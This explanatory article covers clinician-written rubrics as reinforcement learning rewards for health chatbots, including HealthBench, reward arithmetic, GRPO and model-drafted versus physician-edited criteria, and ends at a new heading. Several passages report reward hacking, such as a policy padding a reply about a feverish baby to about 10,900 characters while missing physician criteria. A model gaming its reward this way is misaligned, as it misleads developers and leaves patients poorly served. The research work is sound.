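# Clinician-written rubrics as reinforcement learning rewards for health conversations

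## Why health conversations are trained with checklists

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on questions that have no single right answer. Developers give each question a rubric, which is a list of checkable criteria, such as "tells the user to seek emergency care", each worth a number of points. A second language model, the grader, checks which criteria the answer meets. The points for those criteria add up to a score, and training makes the model more likely to give high-scoring answers.

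Since 2025, developers have used the method on medical and mental-health conversations. Much of this work relies on HealthBench, a public test for which physicians wrote tens of thousands of criteria. But in several of the best-documented training runs, language models wrote most of the criteria, so their results are only indirect evidence about clinician-written criteria.

### How a reward trains a model

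A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Post-training then teaches such a model to answer a question and stop. Lambert divides post-training into three methods: imitation of sample answers, adjustment to human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

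In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes its own answers to prompts instead of copying supplied ones. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the process repeats with new prompts. The reward is the algorithm's only measure of quality, so if long answers happen to score well, the policy learns to write long answers, whether or not anyone wanted them. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure.

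So the choice of reward matters a great deal, and before rubrics developers had two main sources for it.

Reinforcement learning can reward a model using an automatic check of its result, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running tests on code. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits these checks with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, because a fixed rule is hard to exploit and so permits long training runs. Some medical tasks, chiefly exam questions, can also be checked this way. But *Baichuan-M2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese medical model, argues that such tasks are poor training for consultations, because models that do well on licensing exams often underperform in practical clinical decisions, where information is missing, the facts emerge over several turns and the model's manner matters.

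In one HealthBench question, a parent asks whether to call a doctor after a child has bumped their head. A good reply might ask the child's age, list the signs that call for urgent care, and calm the parent down. Another might start with the warning signs and ask nothing. The two replies could have almost no sentences in common, and there is no answer key for a program to compare them with.

Human preference is the other source of reward. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their picks, and its prediction becomes the reward. This works for any subject, including the example of the child's head. Wolfe objects that it takes many comparisons and gives up control over particular qualities, since each pick combines accuracy, tone and completeness into one judgment.

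Raters also bring their own biases. When OpenAI had people rank replies to requests about self-harm, some raters favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no help to someone in another country. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report this case in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* and add that fixing such a fault often means relabelling the data or collecting more.

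Length and polish are the best-known of these habits. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among those that raters chose. A reward model can therefore learn to treat length as a stand-in for quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of four reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. They showed only a slight preference for jargon, choosing the answer that used it 54.4% of the time when the other did not.

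The same researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest roughly constant, and compared reward models' preferences between the paired answers with people's. For jargon and for vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. For lists, they mostly agreed with people, so any fault there lies in the raters' taste. The experiment used 100 general chat and research questions per feature, so it didn't measure health answers directly. Still, the reward models tended to score vague replies full of technical terms too high, and such replies are a poor way to answer a frightened parent.

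A rubric is an attempt to keep some of the strengths of both. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a middle ground, because each criterion gets a yes or no, as in an automatic check, but the list can cover qualities that an answer key can't. A developer can also read the list and see why an answer scored as it did. Rubrics don't remove the pressure towards longer answers, and *Reward Bias Substitution* points to a rubric-trained model whose answers also grew longer.

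### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 as a test for finished models. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the company built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. The conversations span 26 medical specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Some are a single message and others have several turns, but all end with a user message, and the model being tested writes the reply.

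*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares HealthBench with its own Chinese benchmark, describes HealthBench's conversations as largely model-generated, with further prompts from people trying to provoke failures and from search queries. The physicians mainly contributed the rubrics. Each conversation has its own rubric, and the median rubric has 11 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points.

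Most criteria give points for including something. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one worth 7 points: "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections". Others subtract points for a harmful statement, such as 8 points for advising a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria for the 3,611 English-language questions that Agnoli and colleagues used describe content to avoid.

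Negative points can also punish an omission. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from a test of their own company's medical assistant. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a joint bleed that will not stop, and that the patient's blood pressure is falling despite treatment. They list four criteria:

- telling the user to call for help within the first sentence or two (+10)
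- failing to direct the user to emergency help (−10)
- mentioning fluid resuscitation (+7)
- recommending clotting-factor replacement with a specific dose (+8)

The assistant's answer mentioned fluids and factor replacement but gave no dose and didn't tell the clinician to call for help. It earned 7 points and lost 10, for a total of −3. Dividing this by 25, the sum of the positive points, gives a score of −0.12. Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative score to zero. In Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, a single answer can keep a negative score, and only the average has a floor.

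OpenAI sorted the conversations into seven themes. The counts below come from Inspect Evals, and the descriptions follow Ravichandran and colleagues.

| Theme | What it tests | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Fitting advice to local resources, norms and diseases | 1,097 |
| Responding under uncertainty | Admitting doubt where the case or the evidence is unclear | 1,071 |
| Expertise-tailored communication | Matching the wording to a layperson or a professional | 919 |
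| Context seeking | Noticing that important details are missing and asking for them | 594 |
| Emergency referrals | Sending people to urgent care when they need it, and only then | 482 |
| Health data tasks | Summarising notes, interpreting lab results, drafting documents | 477 |
| Response depth | Giving as much detail as the task needs | 360 |

Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes, according to the quality it measures. Completeness accounts for 39% of criteria and accuracy for 33%, so most criteria concern what an answer contains and whether it is true. Context awareness, which includes asking a clarifying question when one is needed, accounts for 16%. Communication quality, which includes how clearly the answer is written, accounts for 8%, and instruction following for 4%.

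HealthBench's official grader is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In OpenAI's own check, it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Others often use a cheaper model. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found GPT-4.1 slow and expensive and used GPT-5 mini, while Inspect Evals defaults to GPT-4o mini. Changing the grader can change the scores. With GPT-4o mini as grader, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22, compared with OpenAI's published 0.16, although GPT-4o stayed at 0.32. HealthBench scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers used the same grader.

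Papers often refer to two subsets of HealthBench. HealthBench Consensus contains the 3,671 conversations to which at least one of 34 consensus criteria applies. These criteria describe behaviours that more than one physician validated, so a failure is harder to attribute to one doctor's opinion. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations that the models of early 2025 handled badly. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model when HealthBench launched, scored 0.60 on the full test but 0.32 on this subset. GPT-5 later scored 0.46 on the same subset.

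In one early result from this test, physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored 0.13, while the best models in the same comparison scored 0.49. OpenAI cautioned that doctors do not normally answer medical questions in the style of a chat. A brief reply that serves a patient well can still miss most of an 11-item list, so the gap probably reflects written thoroughness more than medical skill. When the same kind of list is used as a reward, training pushes models towards whatever the list measures.

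### From test to training signal

Rubric rewards developed over several papers. Wolfe describes how the instructions for grading models slowly became more detailed until they amounted to checklists. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, had a model judge answers against general written principles and used those judgements as training data. In 2024, Mu and colleagues had a model check narrow yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply to someone talking of self-harm contains an apology that acknowledges their emotional state, and fed its verdicts directly into the reward.

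Those principles and statements applied to every prompt, or to every prompt of a given type. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) groups them with later methods that write new criteria for each prompt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used a model to write a separate checklist for each of 130,000 everyday instructions. It dates from July 2025, around the same time as the medical work, so it is not strictly a forerunner.

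HealthBench had meanwhile shown that grading with rubrics could work for medicine at scale. It was a test, but it gives each answer a score, and that score can be used as a reward in training. Two months later, in July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, released *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained a small model on about 20,000 medical prompts, each with its own rubric, and tested it on HealthBench. In September the *Baichuan-M2* team combined rubrics with simulated patients. Their model, small for the field at 32 billion parameters, scored above 32 out of 100 on HealthBench Hard, which by their account only GPT-5 had done before.

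In both of these training runs, models rather than clinicians drafted the rubric criteria. For the main medical run in *Rubrics as Rewards*, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the criteria from reference answers in existing datasets. For *Baichuan-M2*, clinicians picked and weighted criteria that a model had drafted, and models then expanded that set. Criteria that physicians wrote themselves were used mainly at the end, to test the trained models on HealthBench.

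The obvious reason is the physician time required. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng et al.) took 8 to 16 physician-hours to write each case with its 30 criteria, plus another 2 to 4 hours to check it. At the lowest writing rate, 20,000 training prompts would take 160,000 hours. This overestimates the time needed for rubrics alone because it includes writing the scenario and a reference answer, but even a tenth of it would be beyond most research groups.

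A physician and a model can write the same criterion, such as "asks whether the child has vomited" for the parent's question. The physician has judged that it matters in this case and decided how many points it deserves, whereas the model's version is a prediction, based on an example, of what a clinician would probably want. The prediction may well be right. If it is wrong, or if the model leaves out a warning sign that the example didn't mention, the reward will contain the error, and no clinician will see it before training begins unless one reviews the rubric.

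## How a checklist becomes a change in the model

In each training step, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt. The training algorithm compares their rewards, then slightly adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine how likely the policy is to write each possible next word.

An invented example can run through the whole sequence. A parent writes that their six-week-old has a fever. The rubric has five criteria:

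- A: says the baby needs emergency assessment today (+10)
- B: explains how to take the temperature (+4)
- C: advises on feeding (+3)
- D: lists warning signs (+3)
- E: suggests aspirin (−8)

The policy generates four answers. Answer 1 tells the parent to take the baby to emergency care today but covers nothing else on the list. Answer 2 covers the thermometer, feeding and warning signs but doesn't mention going to emergency care. Answer 3 covers all four useful items. Answer 4 covers the thermometer and feeding, then suggests aspirin.

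Real groups are usually larger. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of reward hacking in medical training, used 8 answers per prompt and 64 prompts per step, for 300 steps.

### From verdicts to a reward

The grader needs instructions for ambiguous criteria. Under the prompt used in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a criterion with several parts counts as met only if the answer satisfies all of them. But if the criterion gives examples after "such as", the answer need not include every example.

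Negative criteria are easy to grade incorrectly. Answer 4 meets criterion E because it suggests aspirin, so the correct verdict is "yes", even though the suggestion makes the answer worse. *Baichuan-M2* reports that graders often judged whether the answer was good instead of whether the unwanted behaviour was present. It uses two separate prompts, one asking whether an answer is acceptable under a positive criterion and the other asking whether it is unacceptable under a negative one.

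The basic reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts divided by a normaliser:

$$r_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j v_{ij}}{N}$$

$r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $K$ is the number of criteria, and $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. The verdict $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the grader decides that answer $i$ meets criterion $j$, and 0 if not. The normaliser $N$ puts long and short rubrics on a common scale. Developers choose $N$ differently, which also affects how they treat negative criteria.

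Gunjal and colleagues divide by the sum of all the weights, $N = \sum_j w_j$, which only makes sense if every weight is positive. In the fever rubric, the −8 would reduce the sum to 12, and answer 3 would score 20/12, or 1.67. They avoid this problem by wording each pitfall so that an answer meets the criterion when it doesn't make the mistake. Criterion E would become "does not suggest aspirin" and carry +8. Their rubrics give each criterion a label instead of points, and each label has a fixed weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.8 for pitfall.

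*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scores answers as in the haemophilia example, dividing by the positive weights alone and clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1:

$$r_i = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_{j} w_j v_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues use the same fraction without the clip.

A further version gives credit for each negative criterion that the answer avoids, and divides by the sum of the absolute weights, meaning the weights with their minus signs removed. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as:

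$$r_i = \frac{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j v_{ij} + \sum_{j:\,w_j<0} |w_j|\,(1 - v_{ij})}{\sum_{j} |w_j|}$$

In the fever example, the denominator is 28, and every answer without aspirin gets 8 points for leaving it out. The arithmetic matches Gunjal and colleagues' formula once criterion E is worded positively. However, the positive wording requires the grader to confirm that aspirin is absent instead of spotting it when it is present.

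| Answer | Criteria met | Points | Reward: positive weights, clipped | Reward: absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 2 | B, C, D | 10 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | B, C, E | −1 | 0 (−0.05 before clipping) | 0.25 |

Both reward columns rank these answers in the same order, but they would rank some others differently. With positive weights and clipping, a refusal to help earns 0. A reply that only recommends aspirin scores −0.40 before clipping, so it also earns 0, and the reward no longer distinguishes a useless reply from a dangerous one. With absolute weights, the aspirin reply earns 0 and the refusal earns 0.29. This separates the two, but it also gives 8 points to a reply that contains no help and places it slightly above answer 4.

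### Comparing the answers in a group

The training algorithm needs a baseline to determine whether a reward should encourage an answer. A reward of 0.50 is good if the policy usually scores 0.20 on that prompt, but poor if it usually scores 0.90.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, gets the baseline from a second model, typically about as large as the policy, that is trained to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. This saves memory, but Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt, because an answer's value depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

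The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage. In the simple form that *Baichuan-M2* uses, it is the reward minus the group's mean:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} r_k$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $\bar{r}$ is their mean reward. With positive weights and clipping, the four fever answers have a mean reward of 0.50, so their advantages are 0, 0, +0.50 and −0.50. The update makes answer 3 more likely and answer 4 less likely, and does not push answers 1 and 2 in either direction.

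*DeepSeekMath*'s original formula also divides by the group's standard deviation $s$, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

For the fever group, $s$ is about 0.35, so dividing by it turns the advantages of +0.50 and −0.50 into +1.41 and −1.41. In a group with rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.45, the best answer is only one point above the mean on a 20-point rubric, but dividing by $s$ again gives advantages of +1.41 and −1.41. A trivial difference, perhaps caused by one doubtful verdict, would push the policy as hard as the difference between giving complete advice and recommending aspirin.

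*Baichuan-M2* leaves out the division to make training more stable and to reduce bias between tasks of different difficulty. According to Lambert, the drawback is that rare successes on hard questions count for less, because the division amplifies a success when almost all the other answers fail.

GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage. In answer 3, it reinforces the sentence about feeding as much as the one about emergency care, because it doesn't track which sentence earned which points. Training can only distinguish between them over many groups of answers, as some sentences appear more often in the high-scoring ones.

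Once training has raised or lowered a token's probability by a set proportion, commonly 20%, the algorithm gives no further credit in that step for moving it the same way. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on large-scale training, shows that this limit restricts unlikely wording most. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. A policy that rarely opens with "take your baby to hospital now" would therefore learn to do so slowly. *DAPO* and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* set the limit on increases at 28%, and *Baichuan-M2* also allows larger increases than decreases.

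### Ties, and groups that teach nothing

Answers 1 and 2 tie at 0.50, although only answer 1 includes the advice that the baby needs emergency assessment today. That vital advice earns ten points, the same as the thermometer, feeding tips and warning signs combined, and the sum does not show which ten points an answer earned. This step does not train the policy to prefer answer 1, and a policy can learn to make up for missing vital advice with easier points. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one rubric-trained policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for that case.

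If all four answers had received the same score, high or low, each would have equalled the mean, every advantage would have been 0, and the prompt would have contributed nothing to the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups silent. In mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, they arise mostly on questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. Sampling more answers helps with questions of medium difficulty, but not with those the policy always gets right or always gets wrong. *DAPO* reports that the share of all-correct groups kept rising during training, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch.

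Rubric rewards can take many values, so complete ties are less common. Zhang and colleagues measured them while training two small policies, each with two different graders, on medical rubrics that a model had written. With a separate yes-or-no verdict for every criterion and eight answers per group, all the answers tied in 4% to 8% of the groups. Partial ties were far more common, with 31% to 38% of the pairs of answers within a group receiving identical rewards. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead rewrote each medical checklist as one description with a single verdict, and all the answers tied in about two thirds of the groups.

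Clipping negative totals to 0 also creates ties. Suppose all four fever answers suggest aspirin, none mentions emergency care, and each meets at most two of criteria B, C and D. Every total is negative, so every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. Removing the clip would let the policy learn to prefer the least bad answer, but it still wouldn't discourage aspirin, because all four answers lose the same 8 points and subtracting the mean cancels the deduction. The same holds for any criterion that every answer meets or every answer fails, so GRPO can reduce a fault only if at least one sampled answer avoids it.

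One way to break ties is to have the grader rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering yes or no. When Zhang and colleagues did this, pairs tied less often in all eight of their medical and scientific settings, and the trained policies scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. The benefit for health answers looks slight, though. On HealthBench, where the four policies scored between 0.14 and 0.27, two improved and two got worse, none by more than 0.008. Both improvements came with the stronger of the two graders.

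*DAPO* discards groups whose answers all receive the same score and samples new prompts until the batch contains only groups whose scores differ. Adding this step to its other changes raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that generating answers to the discarded prompts still takes time. With rubrics, grading those answers takes time too, because a tie shows only after they are graded. Developers can also add criteria that separate the tied answers.

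### The penalty for drifting

The standard form of GRPO includes a second force, which pulls the policy back towards the model it started from. Training keeps a frozen copy of that model, called the reference model, and compares the probability each of the two assigns to every token. *DeepSeekMath* computes the penalty for one token as:

$$d = \rho - \ln \rho - 1, \qquad \rho = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p}$$

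Here $p$ is the token's probability under the policy, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference model, and $\rho$ is the ratio between them. If the two probabilities are equal, $\rho$ is 1 and the penalty $d$ is 0. If training has doubled the token's probability, the penalty is 0.19, and if training has halved it, the penalty is 0.31. The algorithm multiplies the penalty by a coefficient $\beta$, which is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and subtracts the result from the quantity it maximizes. Averaged over many tokens, $d$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and papers usually call $d$ the KL penalty.

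The penalty is meant to protect against a faulty reward. The starting model already writes fluent and mostly sensible text, so a policy that stays close to it is less likely to learn strange answers that happen to score well.

Several developers leave the penalty out anyway. *DAPO* argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. But *DAPO* trains on mathematics and checks each result against a known answer, and that reward is much harder to exploit than one from a grader working through a medical checklist. *Baichuan-M2*, which does use rubrics, omits the penalty to avoid holding back the growth of the reward and to save the computation needed to run the reference model.

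*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether the penalty prevents reward hacking in medical training, using policies trained on automatically generated checklists. Without a penalty, the trained policy did worse than the untrained model on HealthBench's physician-written consensus criteria. A coefficient of 0.04 recovered most of that loss, but the policy's answers also returned to nearly their original length, and most of its gain on the rest of HealthBench disappeared. The penalty prevented the damage largely by keeping the policy from learning, so developers who drop it may lose less protection than its purpose suggests. Without it, however, they depend more on the rubric and the grader being right.

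### What grading costs

An exam answer needs only one check, but an answer graded with a rubric needs a verdict on every criterion. Gunjal and colleagues use 16 answers per prompt and 7 to 20 criteria per rubric, so each prompt requires 112 to 320 verdicts. A single pass through 20,000 prompts requires 2.2 to 6.4 million verdicts, and the same number of grader calls if the grader judges each criterion in a separate call.

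For any one answer, those calls all begin with the same dialogue and differ only in the criterion at the end. *Baichuan-M2*'s grading system sends calls that share a dialogue to the same running copy of the grader. That copy reuses its stored calculations for the dialogue and processes only the new criterion. The team says this made grading substantially more efficient. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, likewise report that grading one criterion at a time raises the cost by far less than it raises the number of calls.

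Developers can also put several criteria into one call. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) allows up to four per call. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sends the whole rubric and gets back a verdict for each criterion, so its 512 answers per step need 512 calls. With rubrics of 20 to 30 criteria, grading each criterion separately would take about 10,000 to 15,000 calls per step.

When Zhang and colleagues switched from separate calls to one call for the full list, ties between answers increased by an amount that varied by subject. Ties between pairs of medical answers rose by only 1 to 3 percentage points. With their smaller grader, ties between scientific answers rose from 33% to 57% for one policy and from 26% to 64% for the other. Across both subjects, the single call produced the better policy in 6 of 16 comparisons. On HealthBench the differences were again below 0.01, so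 using a single call is reasonable for medical training, at least with models this small.

Implicit aggregation also needs only one call per answer, but it gives no separate verdicts, so the developer can't see which criteria produced the reward. In Gunjal and colleagues' version, the grader receives the whole rubric with its weights and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the developers rescale to between 0 and 1. GRPO then uses this reward like any other.

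Another way to save money is to make each verdict cheaper. A grader normally writes out its verdict, often with an explanation, but *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which it writes nothing. Software compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the grader's next word and converts the difference into a score between 0 and 1. Because the score isn't limited to two values, it should leave fewer exact ties. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two commercial models designed to return such probabilities directly. One of them, Jev, judged about 5,000 pairs, each made up of an answer and a criterion, for six cents, while conventional language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. Each of the two models was significantly less accurate than the conventional graders in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. However, the tests used existing human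 judgments, and nobody trained a policy on the verdicts.

Some methods use more computation to try to get a better reward signal. *MatrixReward* (2026) compares answers in pairs, criterion by criterion. This takes 112 grader calls per group of answers, compared with 8 for scoring each answer once. Over a full run on open-ended tasks, its grader processed 2 billion tokens instead of 70 million. The trained model averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 57.4 for the better of the two methods that used less computation. Judging all the criteria for a pair in one request cut the tokens by 74% and lowered the average by only 0.8 points.

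The choice of grader also affects cost. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate grader, was substantially more expensive to run than OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They give this as part of the reason that weak graders remain common in rubric training.

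## Who writes the criteria: physicians, or models working from their examples

Few developers can afford to have physicians write a rubric for every training prompt. Having a language model write the rubrics is cheaper, and HealthBench's physician-written rubrics allow a direct test of this option. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model once on the physicians' rubrics and once on a language model's, then compared the results.

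### The same training with different authors

The researchers set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing. They used the GRPO algorithm to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 3,500 of the others. Five training runs differed only in the source of the reward. The first used the physicians' rubrics. The second used rubrics that a model wrote after reading the question and a reference answer (a sample of a good reply). In the third, the rubric-writing model saw no reference answer. In the last two, the grader rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric, with a reference answer in one run and without one in the other. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model to imitate expert answers. They graded all six models on the test conversations using the physicians' criteria.

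| Source of the training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 0.359 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 0.348 |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 0.320 |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 0.317 |
| Rating from 1 to 10, without a reference answer | 0.239 |
| Imitation of expert answers | 0.204 |

The model's rubrics did about as well as the physicians'. The gap of 0.011 in the model's favour is equivalent to raising eleven of the 1,000 answers from zero to full marks, which is too little to show that models write better criteria. But the final grading also used the physicians' criteria, which should have favoured their rubrics, and those rubrics still did no better.

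The evidence that any rubric beats a reference answer is much weaker. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant "significantly surpasses" rating with a reference answer, but the gap is 0.003, or three answers in 1,000. They also had six different models write rubrics without reference answers. The policies trained on these rubrics scored between 0.311 and 0.342, so the worst fell slightly below the reference rating's 0.317. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they raised the headline gain of their main medical run from 28% to 31% but left these scores and the wording unchanged.

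Reference answers made more difference than whether a physician or a model wrote the rubrics. When OpenAI's o3-mini wrote them, access to reference answers raised the trained policy's score from 0.324 to 0.359. Licensed clinicians vetted an ideal answer for 4,203 of the HealthBench conversations, so criteria that a model derives from these answers still reflect clinicians' judgement. Physicians may therefore not need to write the criteria themselves, provided they have approved an answer for the model to work from.

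It also tested the physicians' criteria more than their weights, because all three rubric runs used implicit aggregation, which does not add up the points the physicians assigned.

The main medical run in the same paper took its reference answers from existing datasets and had less clinical input. GPT-4o's rubrics for this run have 7.5 criteria on average, compared with HealthBench's median of 11. Only 13% of the criteria describe pitfalls, whereas about 30% of the criteria for HealthBench's English-language questions describe content to avoid. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but a good answer does show a model what to include more readily than what to leave out. Half of the run's 20,166 prompts ask for a diagnosis. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *ClinAlign* that the set consists mainly of exam-style questions that are not grounded in physicians' real practice.

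### Extending a few expert criteria to many prompts

Most developers don't have a physician's rubric or a vetted answer for each prompt, so they start from a smaller amount of clinical work and try to use it to cover more prompts.

The team behind *Baichuan-M2* first asked language models to write rubrics from a few examples. The rubrics were too similar from case to case, and some missed the central points. The team then brought clinicians into the process:

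1. Medical experts define the dimensions to assess, such as diagnostic accuracy, the logic of the questions asked, treatment, empathy and ethics.
2. Language models write a large pool of candidate criteria for those dimensions.
3. The company's own clinical experts pick the candidates that suit the particular case.
4. The experts give each chosen criterion a whole-number weight from −10 to 10.
5. Language models use these rubrics as seeds and write many more in the same style.

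The team used the expanded set to train a separate model, the rubric generator, which writes criteria for new cases during policy training. Larger models wrote better rubrics but cost too much to run at that stage, so the team trained its own generator.

To check the generator, the team compared its criteria with clinicians' choices on 100 cases and reported 92.7% consistency. This is less impressive than it sounds because GPT-4.1 judged the comparison, and two criteria counted as consistent if they belonged to the same dimension. For the parent whose child has bumped their head, "asks whether the child has vomited" and "asks whether the child has any allergies" would match because both concern questions a doctor should ask, although only the first checks for a sign of serious head injury. The clinicians also chose from criteria that models had drafted, so the comparison could not detect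 a useful criterion that all the models had omitted.

The finished model's score on HealthBench Hard doesn't isolate the generator's contribution either, because the team also used simulated patients and several stages of training.

In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model, not clinicians, write new criteria. Their method, ORBIT, stores physicians' rubrics for the roughly 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside the Hard subset in a searchable database. For each new dialogue, ORBIT retrieves the conversations and individual criteria closest to it in meaning, and another model reorders them by relevance. The language model then writes a rubric for the new dialogue, using these results as examples. This produced 25,020 criteria for 2,082 medical dialogues, or about 12 each.

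Training on those dialogues raised the HealthBench Hard score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.070 to 0.275. The score reached 0.336 with about 8,000 dialogues and 0.373 with 28,000. Because the seeds and the test come from the same benchmark, some of the gain may come from learning what HealthBench's physicians tend to ask for.

A smaller experiment, with a different grader, shows what the physicians' examples added. The untrained model scored 0.072. Training on rubrics written without the retrieved examples raised the score to 0.107, and training on rubrics written with them raised it to 0.179, about three times the improvement. The examples also made the rubrics more specific to each case. Among the pairs of criteria that the researchers compared across cases, 1.29% were near-duplicates without the examples and 0.08% with them. This fits the Baichuan team's complaint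 that models on their own write much the same rubric every time.

The improvement was uneven. On HealthBench Hard, the policy trained on 28,000 dialogues rose from 0.008 to 0.489 on completeness but fell from 0.575 to 0.421 on communication quality. Wang and colleagues attribute a smaller drop in communication quality to the rubrics' safety constraints.

### Physicians as editors

Lyu and colleagues used much more clinical labour, and recorded how much. They began with 103,575 questions people had asked chatbots, each with two competing answers, and used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical ones. Physicians then chose the better answer in each pair, with three separate judgements per pair. All three agreed on only 55.2% of the pairs, and the majority decided the rest. The physicians agreed with one another more than with the users who had originally compared the answers.

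GPT-5.1 then drafted 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using the two answers and the physicians' preference. One physician reviewed the draft, marking errors, unclear wording and missing clinical checks. A second physician audited the changes, and the rubric went back for another round unless both approved it. About 75% of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none took more than three.

The project took 111 physicians 632.2 hours and cost $15,172.80, or just over five minutes and $2.16 per rubric. Each rubric went through an average of 1.34 rounds with two physicians in each, so a single review took about two minutes, or less if some of the recorded time was spent choosing between answers. In two minutes a physician can notice a wrong or ambiguous criterion, but has little time to think about what the list leaves out.

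Lyu and colleagues measured the effect of the editing by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same questions with different rubrics. The last two columns below come from LLMEval-Med, a medical test built from health records and expert-designed scenarios.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | Full HealthBench | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.052 | 0.406 | 0.392 | 0.661 |
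| GPT-5.1's drafts | 0.212 | 0.469 | 0.392 | 0.853 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 0.229 | 0.510 | 0.461 | 0.817 |
| Criteria derived from principles | 0.244 | 0.511 | 0.422 | 0.807 |

On HealthBench Hard, the drafts account for most of the gain, and the physicians' revisions add only 0.017. The revisions help more on the full HealthBench and on reasoning, but the unrevised drafts did best on safety and ethics. That safety score doesn't support Lyu and colleagues' general claim that physician supervision makes safety-critical behaviour such as triage more consistent, though it may be true of triage.

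The drafts already included some clinical input, because GPT-5.1 was told which answer the physicians preferred. The table therefore measures the value of editing a draft, but not how the policy would have performed without any physician involvement.

### From individual rubrics to general principles

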